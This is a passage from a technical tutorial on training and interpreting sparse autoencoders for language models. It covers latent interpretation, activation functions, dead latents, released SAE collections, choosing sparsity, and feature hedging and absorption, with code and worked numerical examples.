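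It also helps to plot each latent's activation frequency on a logarithmic scale. In the GPT-2 SAEs, most latents in a healthy run were active on one token in 1,000 to one in 100,000. Latents active on more than about one token in 100 tended to be hard to interpret, although they greatly reduced the squared error. An SAE with many of them can therefore have high explained variance and still be of little use.

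### Reading a latent

Interpreting a latent usually starts with the passages on which it is most active, but these alone can suggest the wrong label. Suppose the 20 strongest activations of one latent in the TinyStories SAE are all on the word "dog", which suggests the label "dogs". If the latent also responds to "cat" and "rabbit" at half its maximum strength, "pets" would be a better label. If it responds to "garden" and "because" as well, neither label fits.

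Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises to 98% when the latent's value is above 5 and falls to 25% when the latent is barely active. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would wrongly conclude that the latent responds only to Arabic script.

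A latent's weak activations may matter less than its strong ones, because a stronger activation generally has a larger effect on the output. But they can't be ignored, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated things often seems to have a single meaning when only its strongest examples are examined, and the same can happen with a latent.

Drawing examples at random from all the tokens on which the latent is active gives a fairer picture, but if most activations are weak, most of the examples will be weak too. Bricken and colleagues therefore divided the range from zero to the maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. The function below does the same for one latent:

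```python
def sample(values, n=5, intervals=11):
    # values: one latent's value on every token of a text sample
    edges = torch.linspace(0, values.max().item(), intervals + 1)
    for low, high in zip(edges[:-1], edges[1:]):
        hits = ((values > low) & (values <= high)).nonzero().flatten()
        yield low.item(), hits[torch.randperm(len(hits))[:n]]
```

It returns token positions, which the experimenter looks up in the text. It makes sense to choose a label from some of the examples and test it on others.

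These samples only include tokens on which the latent is active, so they can't reveal tokens that fit the label but leave the latent inactive. For example, the Arabic latent is inactive on the common prefix "al-", where another latent is active instead. To find such tokens, the experimenter has to start from text that fits the label and check whether the latent is active on it.

A label should also fit the latent's effect on the model's output. In a one-layer model this effect is easy to estimate, because the MLP output goes straight into the final residual stream. Multiplying the latent's decoder vector by the output matrix shows roughly which next tokens the latent makes more likely. The estimate ignores the final normalisation, so it is worth checking by subtracting the latent's contribution from the MLP output and running the rest of the model. When Bricken and colleagues did this for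 the Arabic latent, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script.

### The 2023 study

The tutorial is a small relative of Bricken and colleagues' study, *Towards Monosemanticity*:

| | TinyStories tutorial | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model's training text | Children's stories | The Pile, a broad mix of web pages, books, papers and code |
| Activation | MLP output, 1,024 numbers | 512 MLP neurons, after the ReLU |
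| Latents | 16,384 | 512 to 131,072; most analysis on 4,096 |
| Training steps | 30,000 | 1 million |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Activations seen | 123 million | 8 billion |

The study tested whether latents are easier to interpret than neurons. One of the researchers scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which, using samples from the whole range of activation. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons. In an automatic test, the language model Claude used a description of each latent or neuron to predict which next tokens it would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

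Many latents also appeared in a second model that differed only in its random seed. The median correlation between a latent and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This suggests that the latents aren't just accidents of one training run, though they may still depend on the design and training text the two models shared.

Larger SAEs split latents into more specific ones. In an SAE with 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In an SAE with 4,096, three did: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that encode readable text. The researchers hadn't expected the last distinction and found it only by decoding the examples. This splitting makes it doubtful that there is one correct number of latents.

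The SAE was far from a full replacement for the MLP. The version with 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss, and the one with 131,072 recovered 94.5%. As a control, the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on the shuffled model. Many of its latents responded to a single token, which made them easy to describe. In one automatic test, their median score was higher than that of the real model's latents. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned.

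### Faults in the run

**Unshuffled data.** Tokens from the same text have similar activations. Without shuffling, each batch of 4,096 tokens in the tutorial would come from only 16 texts and so contain much less variety. Bricken and colleagues shuffled activations from 40 million texts, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* reports three runs without shuffling that did at least as well on L0 and recovered loss as the shuffled ones. Some of those runs ended early, and the data loader still shuffled the order of the documents. Shuffling adds little overhead, so it is worth keeping, but a run without it may still be usable.

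**Start-of-text tokens.** The first position in a text often has an unusually large activation. In the Goodfire post *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire measured activations there at 14 times the ordinary length in Gemma 2 2B and 55 times in Qwen2.5 3B. In a Qwen text of 1,024 tokens, the first token would account for about three quarters of the total squared length, since 55² is about 3,000. Training would mostly improve the SAE's reconstruction of that token, and explained variance would mostly measure the quality of that reconstruction.

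The simplest remedy is to check the average length of the activation vectors at each position, then leave the first position out of both training and evaluation. The resulting SAE should not be used at that position. In Goodfire's tests, a full-precision SAE trained without first-position tokens had 2.8 times its ordinary error on them with 32,768 latents, and 17 times with 131,072.

Padding can distort the data in a similar way. SAELens' example for a GPT-2 text classifier pads short texts to 256 tokens and passes every position to the SAE, so anyone adapting it should filter out the padding first.

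**Reduced precision.** According to SAELens, SAEs often train poorly in bfloat16 for unknown reasons. Rounding may be one cause. In a decoder vector of length 1 with 1,024 entries, a typical entry is about 1/32 in size, and bfloat16 values near 1/32 are about 0.0001 to 0.0002 apart. Adam's updates are about as large as the learning rate, 0.00005, so rounding would leave many entries unchanged.

In Goodfire's comparison of 11 combinations of number formats, the optimiser's running averages appeared most sensitive to reduced precision. With bfloat16 weights and 32-bit averages, the error on start-of-text tokens was about the same as in full precision. With 8-bit averages it was 23 times as high, although a standard benchmark of 113 classification tasks showed no significant difference. Rounding up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, reduced the factor to 2.1. Reduced precision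 isn't worth the trouble for the tutorial's SAE, because its weights, gradients and running averages take only 512 MiB in full precision.

Training on too few tokens gives the autoencoder few examples of rare properties. A property that occurs on one token in a million would appear only about 123 times in the tutorial run, compared with 8,000 times in Bricken and colleagues' run. They found that more data made latents sharper and easier to interpret. More recently, *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov) suggests that the number of different activations matters more than the total. In its tests of several kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models, reusing stored activations worked as well as computing new ones once there were enough different activations. Bricken and colleagues had found it important not to repeat data, so an SAE trained on reused activations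 should be checked on held-out text.

On the 113 classification tasks, Goodfire's SAEs with 32,768 latents scored the same after 114 million tokens as after 909 million. A run as long as the tutorial's may therefore be enough for common properties, but the benchmark provides little evidence about rare ones.

The trained SAE accepts any vector of 1,024 numbers, so applying it to the residual stream instead of the MLP output raises no error but returns meaningless latents. The same can happen if the activations aren't scaled as they were during training, or if TransformerLens processes the model's weights differently than it did during training. The tutorial uses the older hook name `blocks.0.hook_mlp_out`, which corresponds to `blocks.0.mlp.hook_out` in TransformerLens 3.

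An SAE trained only on children's stories is unlikely to have learned latents for program code or legal language, even if the model can process them. Before using an SAE on new text, it helps to compute L0 and explained variance on that text and compare them with their values at the end of training. If L0 is much higher or explained variance is much lower, the latents' labels no longer apply.

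## Sparse autoencoders on larger models: activation functions and dead latents

The L1 penalty pushes the activations of unnecessary latents to zero, but it also shrinks the activations of useful ones. Newer activation functions avoid this by setting some latents to zero and leaving the values of the rest unchanged. They became standard for SAEs on larger models, along with methods for preventing dead latents, which never or almost never activate.

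### TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

Suppose an SAE has five latents and processes a batch of two tokens. The encoder first computes a pre-activation for each latent, which is its value before the activation function:

| Rule | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | 6.0, 3.0, 2.5, 0.3, −1.0 | 0.4, −0.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2 |
| ReLU | 6.0, 3.0, 2.5, 0.3, 0 | 0.4, 0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 6.0, 3.0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1.2, 0.9, 0 |
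| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 6.0, 3.0, 2.5, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1.2, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU | 6.0, 0, 2.5, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.9, 0 |

TopK keeps the k largest values for each token. BatchTopK keeps the 2 × 2 = 4 largest values in the whole batch, so the average is still two per token, but token A gets three and token B gets one. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, here 2.0, 3.5, 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5. On token A it keeps 2.5 and drops 3.0, which the other rules can't do because they never drop a larger value while keeping a smaller one.

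```python
def topk(z, k):                       # z: tokens x latents
    top = torch.relu(z).topk(k, dim=1)
    return torch.zeros_like(z).scatter(1, top.indices, top.values)

def batch_topk(z, k):
    return topk(z.reshape(1, -1), k * len(z)).reshape(z.shape)

def jumprelu(z, theta):               # theta: one threshold per latent
    return z * (z > theta)
```

With TopK and BatchTopK, the loss is just the squared error, and k sets L0 directly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, checked whether TopK avoids shrinkage. They froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searched for the activation values that gave the lowest error. These values were higher on average than the encoder's own for ReLU SAEs, but not for TopK SAEs.

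TopK's weakness is that it uses k latents on every token, even on a start-of-text token that contains almost no information. BatchTopK fixes this but creates a problem after training. In the table, token B keeps only 1.2, but in a batch by itself it would keep 0.9 as well. A latent's value should not depend on which other texts are in the batch, so a fixed threshold replaces the ranking at inference:

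T = average over batches of the smallest value that BatchTopK keeps

For the batch in the table, the smallest value is 1.2. If two more batches gave 1.0 and 1.1, T would be 1.1. The result is a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for every latent, and SAELens saves BatchTopK SAEs in that format.

### How JumpReLU learns its thresholds

JumpReLU SAEs penalise the number of active latents itself:

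loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

A tiny change in a threshold usually switches nothing on or off, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training therefore uses a straight-through estimator, a substitute gradient for the backward pass. For a latent with pre-activation z and threshold θ, the estimated gradient of the count with respect to θ is

−1/ε if z is within ε/2 of θ, and 0 otherwise

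where ε is a setting called the bandwidth. Suppose θ is 2.0, ε is 0.2, and 10 tokens in a batch of 1,000 have a pre-activation between 1.9 and 2.1. Each contributes −5, so the average gradient is −0.05. According to this estimate, raising θ by 0.1 would lower L0 by 0.005, which means switching the latent off on five tokens. That is about right, since roughly half of the ten should lie between 2.0 and 2.1.

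The estimator treats the squared error similarly. When θ rises past a token's pre-activation, the latent's value on that token drops from about θ to 0, so the estimator multiplies −θ/ε by the gradient of the error with respect to that value. Training raises the threshold if doing so reduces the penalty more than it increases the error.

With a narrow bandwidth, few tokens fall inside the window, so the thresholds update slowly. A wide window includes tokens that a small change in θ wouldn't affect. The right width also depends on how the recipe scales its activations, so it isn't safe to copy a value between recipes. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.001 with activations scaled to a mean squared length of 1. For Anthropic's version of the penalty, the suggested value in SAELens is 2.0, with much longer activations.

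SAELens recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU and labels TopK, like L1, a legacy architecture. It describes BatchTopK as easy to train and JumpReLU as possibly better but trickier. With the original JumpReLU penalty, it advises training on 2 billion tokens or more, and raising the bandwidth if L0 doesn't fall. BatchTopK is the better choice for a first attempt. In the TinyStories run from the previous section, this means replacing the `sae` setting:

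```python
sae=BatchTopKTrainingSAEConfig(k=100, d_in=1024, d_sae=16 * 1024)
```

### Sixteen million latents on GPT-4

In a study first released in 2024, Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained their largest TopK SAE, with 16 million latents, on GPT-4's residual stream activations for 40 billion tokens. They took the activations from five sixths of the way through the model.

Dead latents were a major obstacle at this size. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not activated for 10 million tokens. In their tests, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. In an earlier Anthropic SAE, only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive.

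They used two remedies. One is tied initialisation, in which each latent's encoder vector starts parallel to its decoder vector, as in the previous section's code. If the two vectors were unrelated, a latent would often be active where its decoder vector only adds error, and training would probably push the latent's value down until it was never in the top k.

The other remedy is an auxiliary loss called AuxK. It gives dead latents the task of rebuilding whatever the live ones missed:

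1. Compute the error of the normal reconstruction, e = x − x̂.
2. Among the dead latents only, keep those with the largest pre-activations, typically 512.
3. Multiply their values by their decoder vectors and add the results, to get an estimate ê of the error.
4. Add ‖e − ê‖² / 32 to the loss.

AuxK gives dead latents, which otherwise get no gradient, a gradient towards directions that the SAE reconstructs badly. It adds only about 10% to the compute because it reuses the encoder's output. With both remedies, 7% of the 16 million latents were dead at the end of training.

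### What the scaling relations predict

Gao and colleagues trained many smaller SAEs on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the error, as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average activation. With n latents, of which k are active, and natural logarithms:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second term doesn't depend on n, so it is a floor that no number of latents can get below. The formula gives:

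| | 16,384 latents | 131,072 latents | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 32 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| k = 128 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The floor may reflect structure in the activations that a sparse sum can't capture, or noise. The formula applies only when k is far below the width of the residual stream.

Wider SAEs also need more training tokens. The number of tokens before the error stopped improving grew with the number of latents, n, roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4. Eight times as many latents would then need about 3.5 to 4 times as many tokens. Each token also takes up to eight times as much compute, so total compute would grow up to about 30-fold. The highest usable learning rate fell in proportion to 1/√n. At the same k, larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error.

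The GPT-4 SAE also shows that recovered loss can overstate an SAE's quality. It scored 98.2% on that measure, but with its reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Gao and colleagues report that many latents still weren't interpretable when judged by random activations instead of the strongest ones.

### Latents that are dead before training starts

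AuxK works well on GPT-2 and GPT-4 but fails on some other models. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with the same recipe on models of language, images, proteins and DNA. Each SAE had 8,192 latents, with 64 active at a time. The share of dead latents ranged from under 5% to over 95%, and in the worst cases AuxK couldn't bring it below 75%. The share also varied within a model. In the protein model ESM3, it was over 80% in early layers and under 20% in later ones.

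The cause is that a few coordinates of the activations in the affected layers have a large offset that hardly changes from token to token. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent whose encoder weight on that coordinate is 0.01 gets about +10 from it on every token, and a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10. If each encoder vector has length 1, the other coordinates usually add or subtract only about 1, so the first latent is always on and the second is always off.

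In general, with μ for the average activation and w for a latent's encoder vector, the pre-activation before training is

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first part is a fixed shift, and only the second part depends on the token. Simon and colleagues measure the balance between them with the ratio γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. If encoder vectors start in random directions, the expected shares of dead latents over 100,000 tokens follow from γ alone:

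share never above zero = Φ(−4.26/γ)

share never in the top 64 = Φ(2.42 − 4.26/γ)

Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. The value 4.26 is roughly the largest of 100,000 standard normal samples, and 2.42 is the cutoff for the top 64 of 8,192.

| γ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

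The prediction for γ = 15 matches AlphaFold3, a protein-structure model with about that ratio, where 98% of latents were dead before training. For ESM3, with a ratio of about 8, the formula predicted 97%, but only 83% were dead. Real activations are sometimes more extreme than the formula assumes, and these can activate latents that the formula predicts are dead.

Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the initial death rate was 0.89 when latents that never made the top k were counted as dead, and 0.82 when those that never rose above zero were. To test whether the relationship was causal, Simon and colleagues also generated artificial activations and varied only the offset, and the death rate rose steadily with γ.

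### Why training is slow to revive them, and the repair

In principle, the SAE can learn to subtract the offset through its decoder bias, b_d. Simon and colleagues found that this takes too long when γ is high. At γ of 5 or less, the bias reached about 99% of the average activation within 200,000 steps. At 30 or more, it had covered only 50% to 70% of the distance after 2 million steps.

Latents that are above zero but never in the top k recover fairly quickly, because the active latents shrink during training and make room for them. Latents that are always below zero can only recover through the bias. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias, these latents stayed dead permanently. AuxK can't revive them, because it applies a ReLU to the dead latents, so those below zero get no gradient. It mainly stops further latents from dropping below zero during training.

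The fix is to initialise b_d at the centre of the activations, preferably their geometric median. In the middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training and about 25% with AuxK, but almost none with the centred bias. The surviving latents were also more useful. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents had close matches for 100 of 187 known biological properties, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents had matches for 73.

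Gao and colleagues had already started the bias there, but not all recipes do. For the language models in Simon and colleagues' study, the choice hardly mattered, and all of them could reach zero dead latents anyway. They had at most about 410 million parameters, though, so it makes sense to measure γ before training on a larger one:

```python
def outlier_ratio(acts):              # acts: tokens x width
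    x = torch.nn.functional.layer_norm(acts, acts.shape[-1:])
    return (x.mean(0).norm() / x.std(0).norm()).item()
```

Even with centring, 58% of latents were dead after training on activations from the DNA model Evo1. Four directions out of 4,096 contain 99% of the variance in these activations, so only latents close to those directions ever reach the top k. PCA whitening, which rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, kept these latents from dying.

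### Massive activations on a few tokens

Huge activations on a few tokens, such as the start-of-text tokens in the previous section, are a different kind of outlier that can distort an SAE even when most of its latents stay alive. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models lies along a single direction. The paper's SAEs for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

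The outliers also made the latents that seemed most important differ between training runs. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one, and checked whether the top 50 had a close match in an SAE trained from a different random seed. In GPT-2, 5.5% had a match with TopK, 17.5% with BatchTopK and 11.5% with JumpReLU, compared with 100% with ReLU and an L1 penalty. An SAE can rebuild the dominant direction with one latent that points along it, or with several slanted latents whose other components cancel out. TopK doesn't favour either solution, so the result varies between runs. The L1 penalty favours the single latent because that solution has a smaller total activation.

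Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK raised the share in GPT-2 to 94.9%, with less than 1% change in L0 or in the error outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan instead recommend removing the dominant direction before the encoder and adding it back after the decoder. Leaving out the first token is simpler but doesn't always work. In Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen2.5 7B the share stayed at 99.7%. These were small SAEs trained for about 16 passes over the same 5 million tokens, so the exact percentages may differ for longer runs.

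### Released collections

Most newcomers don't need to train an SAE, because large collections are free to download:

| Collection | Models | Layers and sites | Latents per SAE | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | All layers of 2B and 9B; residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | 16K to 1M | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and instruction-tuned | All layers; the same three sites | 16K and 256K; up to 1M at four layers | JumpReLU |
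| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B-A3B | All layers; residual stream | 32K to 128K | TopK |

The original Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Google DeepMind (2024) estimated that the project used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, and the saved activations took up about 20 pebibytes of disk. Gemma Scope 2 adds transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. To make its SAEs for instruction-tuned models, McDougall and colleagues started with the base-model SAEs and trained them further on chat responses.

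*Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes 544 SAEs, two for each of 272 layers, with k set to 50 or 100. The team used AuxK and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of the SAEs. Only those for Qwen3.5 27B were trained on an instruction-tuned model. He, Wang and colleagues, in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), trained SAEs on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B using 14 H20 GPUs. In June they promised to release the weights within months.

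The website Neuronpedia also lists SAEs for Gemma 4, Olmo 3, gpt-oss and Llama 3.3 70B. It shows the text on which each latent is active, often with an automatically generated label, so users can look for a useful latent before downloading anything.

### Loading an SAE and checking the fit

The code below loads a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and tests it on three neighbouring layers. It uses `tensor_of` from the section on hooks, and `text` is an ordinary passage of several hundred words.

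```python
import torch
from sae_lens import SAE
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
name = "google/gemma-2-2b"
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name, dtype=torch.float32)
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(
    release="gemma-scope-2b-pt-res",
    sae_id="layer_20/width_16k/average_l0_71",
    device="cpu")
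print(sae.cfg.metadata.model_name, sae.cfg.metadata.hook_name)

ids = tokenizer(text, return_tensors="pt").input_ids

def fit(i):
    saved = []
    def hook(module, args, output):
        saved.append(tensor_of(output).clone())
    with model.model.layers[i].register_forward_hook(hook):
        model(ids)
    x = saved[0][0, 1:]               # leave out the start token
    f = sae.encode(x)
    error = (x - sae.decode(f)).pow(2).sum()
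    total = (x - x.mean(0)).pow(2).sum()
    return (f > 0).sum(1).float().mean().item(), (1 - error / total).item()

for i in (19, 20, 21):
    print(i, fit(i))                  # L0 and explained variance
```

In the release name, "pt" (pretrained) means that the SAE belongs to the base model, and "res" means that it belongs to the residual stream. The folder name gives the layer, the width and an average L0 of 71. If everything matches, L0 at layer 20 should be near 71, and explained variance should be higher there than at layers 19 and 21. The differences may be small because the residual stream changes gradually between layers. Some older examples, including the one on Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* page, unpack three values from `from_pretrained`, but it now returns only the SAE.

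A poor fit can have several causes:

- **Layer numbers.** Gemma Scope 2 counts layers from 0, while the table in *Qwen-Scope* counts from 1.
- **Sites with the same name.** Gemma Scope 2's attention SAEs read the heads' outputs before the output matrix mixes them, while those of He and colleagues read the result afterwards. Its MLP SAEs read the output after an extra normalisation, so a hook on the `mlp` module is too early.
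- **The decoder bias.** Some libraries subtract it before the encoder. *Gemma Scope 2* folds that step, and the scaling of the activations, into the released weights, so subtracting the bias again would distort every latent. For the public SAEs that it tests, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) follows the arithmetic of the library that trained them, which does subtract it.
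- **Filtered tokens.** The Qwen team left out activations with extreme lengths during training, most often at the first token in Qwen3 1.7B and 8B. The SAEs may fail on such tokens.

If the model comes from TransformerLens, its weight processing has to match the SAE's training too.

### Training one's own

Training a new SAE makes sense when no released SAE covers the model or site, or when the released ones fit the text of interest poorly, for instance after heavy fine-tuning. Comparing training recipes under controlled conditions also requires training new SAEs.

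According to SAELens, a decent SAE for a real language model takes a matter of hours on one A100 GPU. A rough calculation agrees. Running a model with 2 billion parameters takes about 4 billion operations per token, two for each weight. Training the SAE takes about six for each of its own weights. If the GPU sustains 100 trillion operations per second, about a third of its 16-bit peak, an SAE on Gemma 2 2B's residual stream (2,304 numbers wide) costs:

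| Latents | Tokens | A100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 500 million | 6 |
| 16,384 | 4 billion | 50 |
| 1,048,576 | 4 billion | 370 |

For the small SAE, running the language model accounts for about 90% of this, so saving the activations greatly reduces the compute needed for further runs. At 4 bytes per number, though, the activations for 500 million tokens would fill 4.6 terabytes. The widest SAE needs about 77 GB for its weights, gradients and optimiser averages in 32-bit precision, nearly all the memory of an 80 GB A100. Searching for good settings multiplies every figure in the table, so starting from the published settings of a similar SAE saves compute. If the model is a fine-tuned version of one with released SAEs, continuing to train one of those SAEs should take fewer tokens than training a new one from scratch. McDougall and colleagues took this approach for the instruction-tuned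 Gemma models.

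## Setting the sparsity: tests where the true features are known

Reusing published settings saves compute, but those settings may be wrong. Researchers often treat L0 as a free choice between simpler descriptions and more accurate reconstructions. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that there is a correct L0 and that most released SAEs have an L0 below it.

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers tested SAEs on artificial activations. They chose a set of feature directions, switched features on at random with fixed frequencies and correlations, and added up the active directions to make each activation. Comparing a trained SAE's decoder vectors with the chosen directions shows whether the SAE recovered them.

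### Too few active latents

The smallest of these toy models has five orthogonal features in a 20-dimensional space. Each is active 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 5 × 0.4 = 2. One feature tends to occur with each of the other four, which are unrelated to one another.

A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the four unrelated features each picked up a component of the fifth. When the correlations were negative, the latents picked up a negative component instead. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might then include a negative component of a Harry Potter feature, just because the two rarely occur together.

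An example with two features shows why this happens. Suppose features A and B are at right angles and have strength 1. Of 100 tokens, 10 contain only A, 10 contain only B, 30 contain both, and the rest contain neither. The SAE has two latents, but TopK with k = 1 lets only one be active on each token. In the correct SAE, the latents point along A and B. In the blended SAE, the first latent points along 0.8A + 0.6B and the second along B. Each latent's value is the dot product of its direction with the activation.

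| Token contains | Tokens | Squared error, correct SAE | Squared error, blended SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 10 | 0 | 0.36 |
| B only | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 30 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Total error | | 30 | 4.8 |

When both features are present, the correct SAE can rebuild only one of them. The blended latent has a value of 1.4 and rebuilds 1.12A + 0.84B, which is nearly right. Training therefore favours the blended SAE, although the first latent in that SAE no longer represents A. With k = 2, the correct SAE makes no errors, while the blended SAE still rebuilds A incorrectly when A occurs alone.

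### Why reconstruction plots hide the fault

Papers on SAEs commonly plot reconstruction error against L0 and treat the SAE with the lower error at a given L0 as the better one. In the example, this comparison would favour the blended SAE.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same problem in a toy model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE they built from the true features and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. A training method that found the true features would therefore look worse on the plot than one that mixed them together. They also prove, for a simplified setting, that below the true L0 the correct solution isn't a local minimum of the error, so a better starting point wouldn't help.

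An L0 that is too high also produces mixed latents, because several combinations of latents can reconstruct the same activation. For example, a latent pointing along A + B and another along −B add up to A. Reconstruction error alone therefore no longer identifies the true features. In the 50-feature model, though, many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, while every latent was affected at an L0 of 5.

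An SAE also recovers more easily from an L0 that starts too high than from one that starts too low. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE still found the correct features. When they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

### Estimating the right L0 on a real model

Mixing tends to make latents resemble each other, because many of them pick up parts of the same features. In the two-feature example, the cosine similarity between the two decoder vectors is 0 for the correct SAE and 0.6 for the blended one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore use the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder vectors as a proxy:

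```python
def decoder_similarity(w, chunk=1024):    # w: latents x width
    w = torch.nn.functional.normalize(w, dim=1)
    n = len(w)
    total = sum((w[i:i + chunk] @ w.T).abs().sum().item()
                for i in range(0, n, chunk))
    return (total - n) / (n * (n - 1))    # leaves out self-pairs
```

In the 50-feature model, this measure was lowest at the true L0. To test it on real models, they trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents and a range of L0 values on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They then compared the measure with sparse probing results on more than 100 tasks. Sparse probing trains classifiers that can each use only a few latents.

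In both models, the similarity rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best near the same point. Llama's curve had a clear minimum there. The curve for layer 5 of Gemma was almost flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, so it can be used to rule out a low L0 but not to find the best one. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, including the Gemma Scope SAE in the previous section's code, which has an L0 of 71. That value may be too low, but this study doesn't establish that, because the SAE has a different width and comes from a layer the study didn't test.

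A high L0 degraded JumpReLU SAEs less than BatchTopK SAEs, probably because BatchTopK applies a single threshold to all latents, which can be too low for some and too high for others.

The proxy's agreement with probing is useful evidence, but it doesn't establish that about 200 features are active on a typical token. Probing measures which SAE works best for a set of classification tasks, and the best L0 for another purpose could differ.

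### Too few latents in total

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE also mixes features when it has fewer latents than the model has features. They call this hedging. In their simplest case, the SAE has one latent for two features, a "parent" and a "child" that occurs only with its parent. Suppose the parent occurs alone on 20 tokens out of 100 and with the child on five. A latent that points exactly along the parent leaves a total squared error of 5. Tilting it about 13 degrees towards the child reduces the error to 3.8. The SAE they trained with these frequencies learned a similar tilt, with about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent.

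One test for hedging in language models adds 64 latents to a trained SAE and continues training. If an old latent contained part of a feature that a new latent now represents, the old latent's decoder vector should lose that part. As a control, the original SAE is trained on the same extra tokens without adding latents. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536.

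In one case, a newly added latent responded to HTML stylesheets. The old latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking stylesheets.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Making an SAE wider reduces hedging but creates other problems. One is feature splitting. For example, a small SAE had a single base64 latent, while a larger one had three. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found another example while testing whether SAE latents identify the first letter of a word. One Gemma Scope SAE had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and words starting with a lowercase l. This kind of splitting is mostly harmless, because both latents are easy to find and have clear meanings.

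Absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 appears to mean "starts with S". It is active on most words that start with S, but not on " short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active there instead. A linear probe finds a direction for "starts with S", and latent 1085's decoder vector has a component along it about a fifth as large as latent 6510's. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on " short" as latent 6510 usually is on other S words, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction.

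Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses this contribution. They prompted it for a word's first letter and set latents to zero one at a time. For " short", latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. The effect disappeared when they first removed the latent's component along the probe direction.

The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Suppose " short" contains two features of strength 1, "starts with S" and "short":

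| | Value of S latent | Value of "short" latent | Decoder vector of "short" latent | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 1 | 1 | short | 2 |
| Full absorption | 0 | 1 | short + S | 1 |

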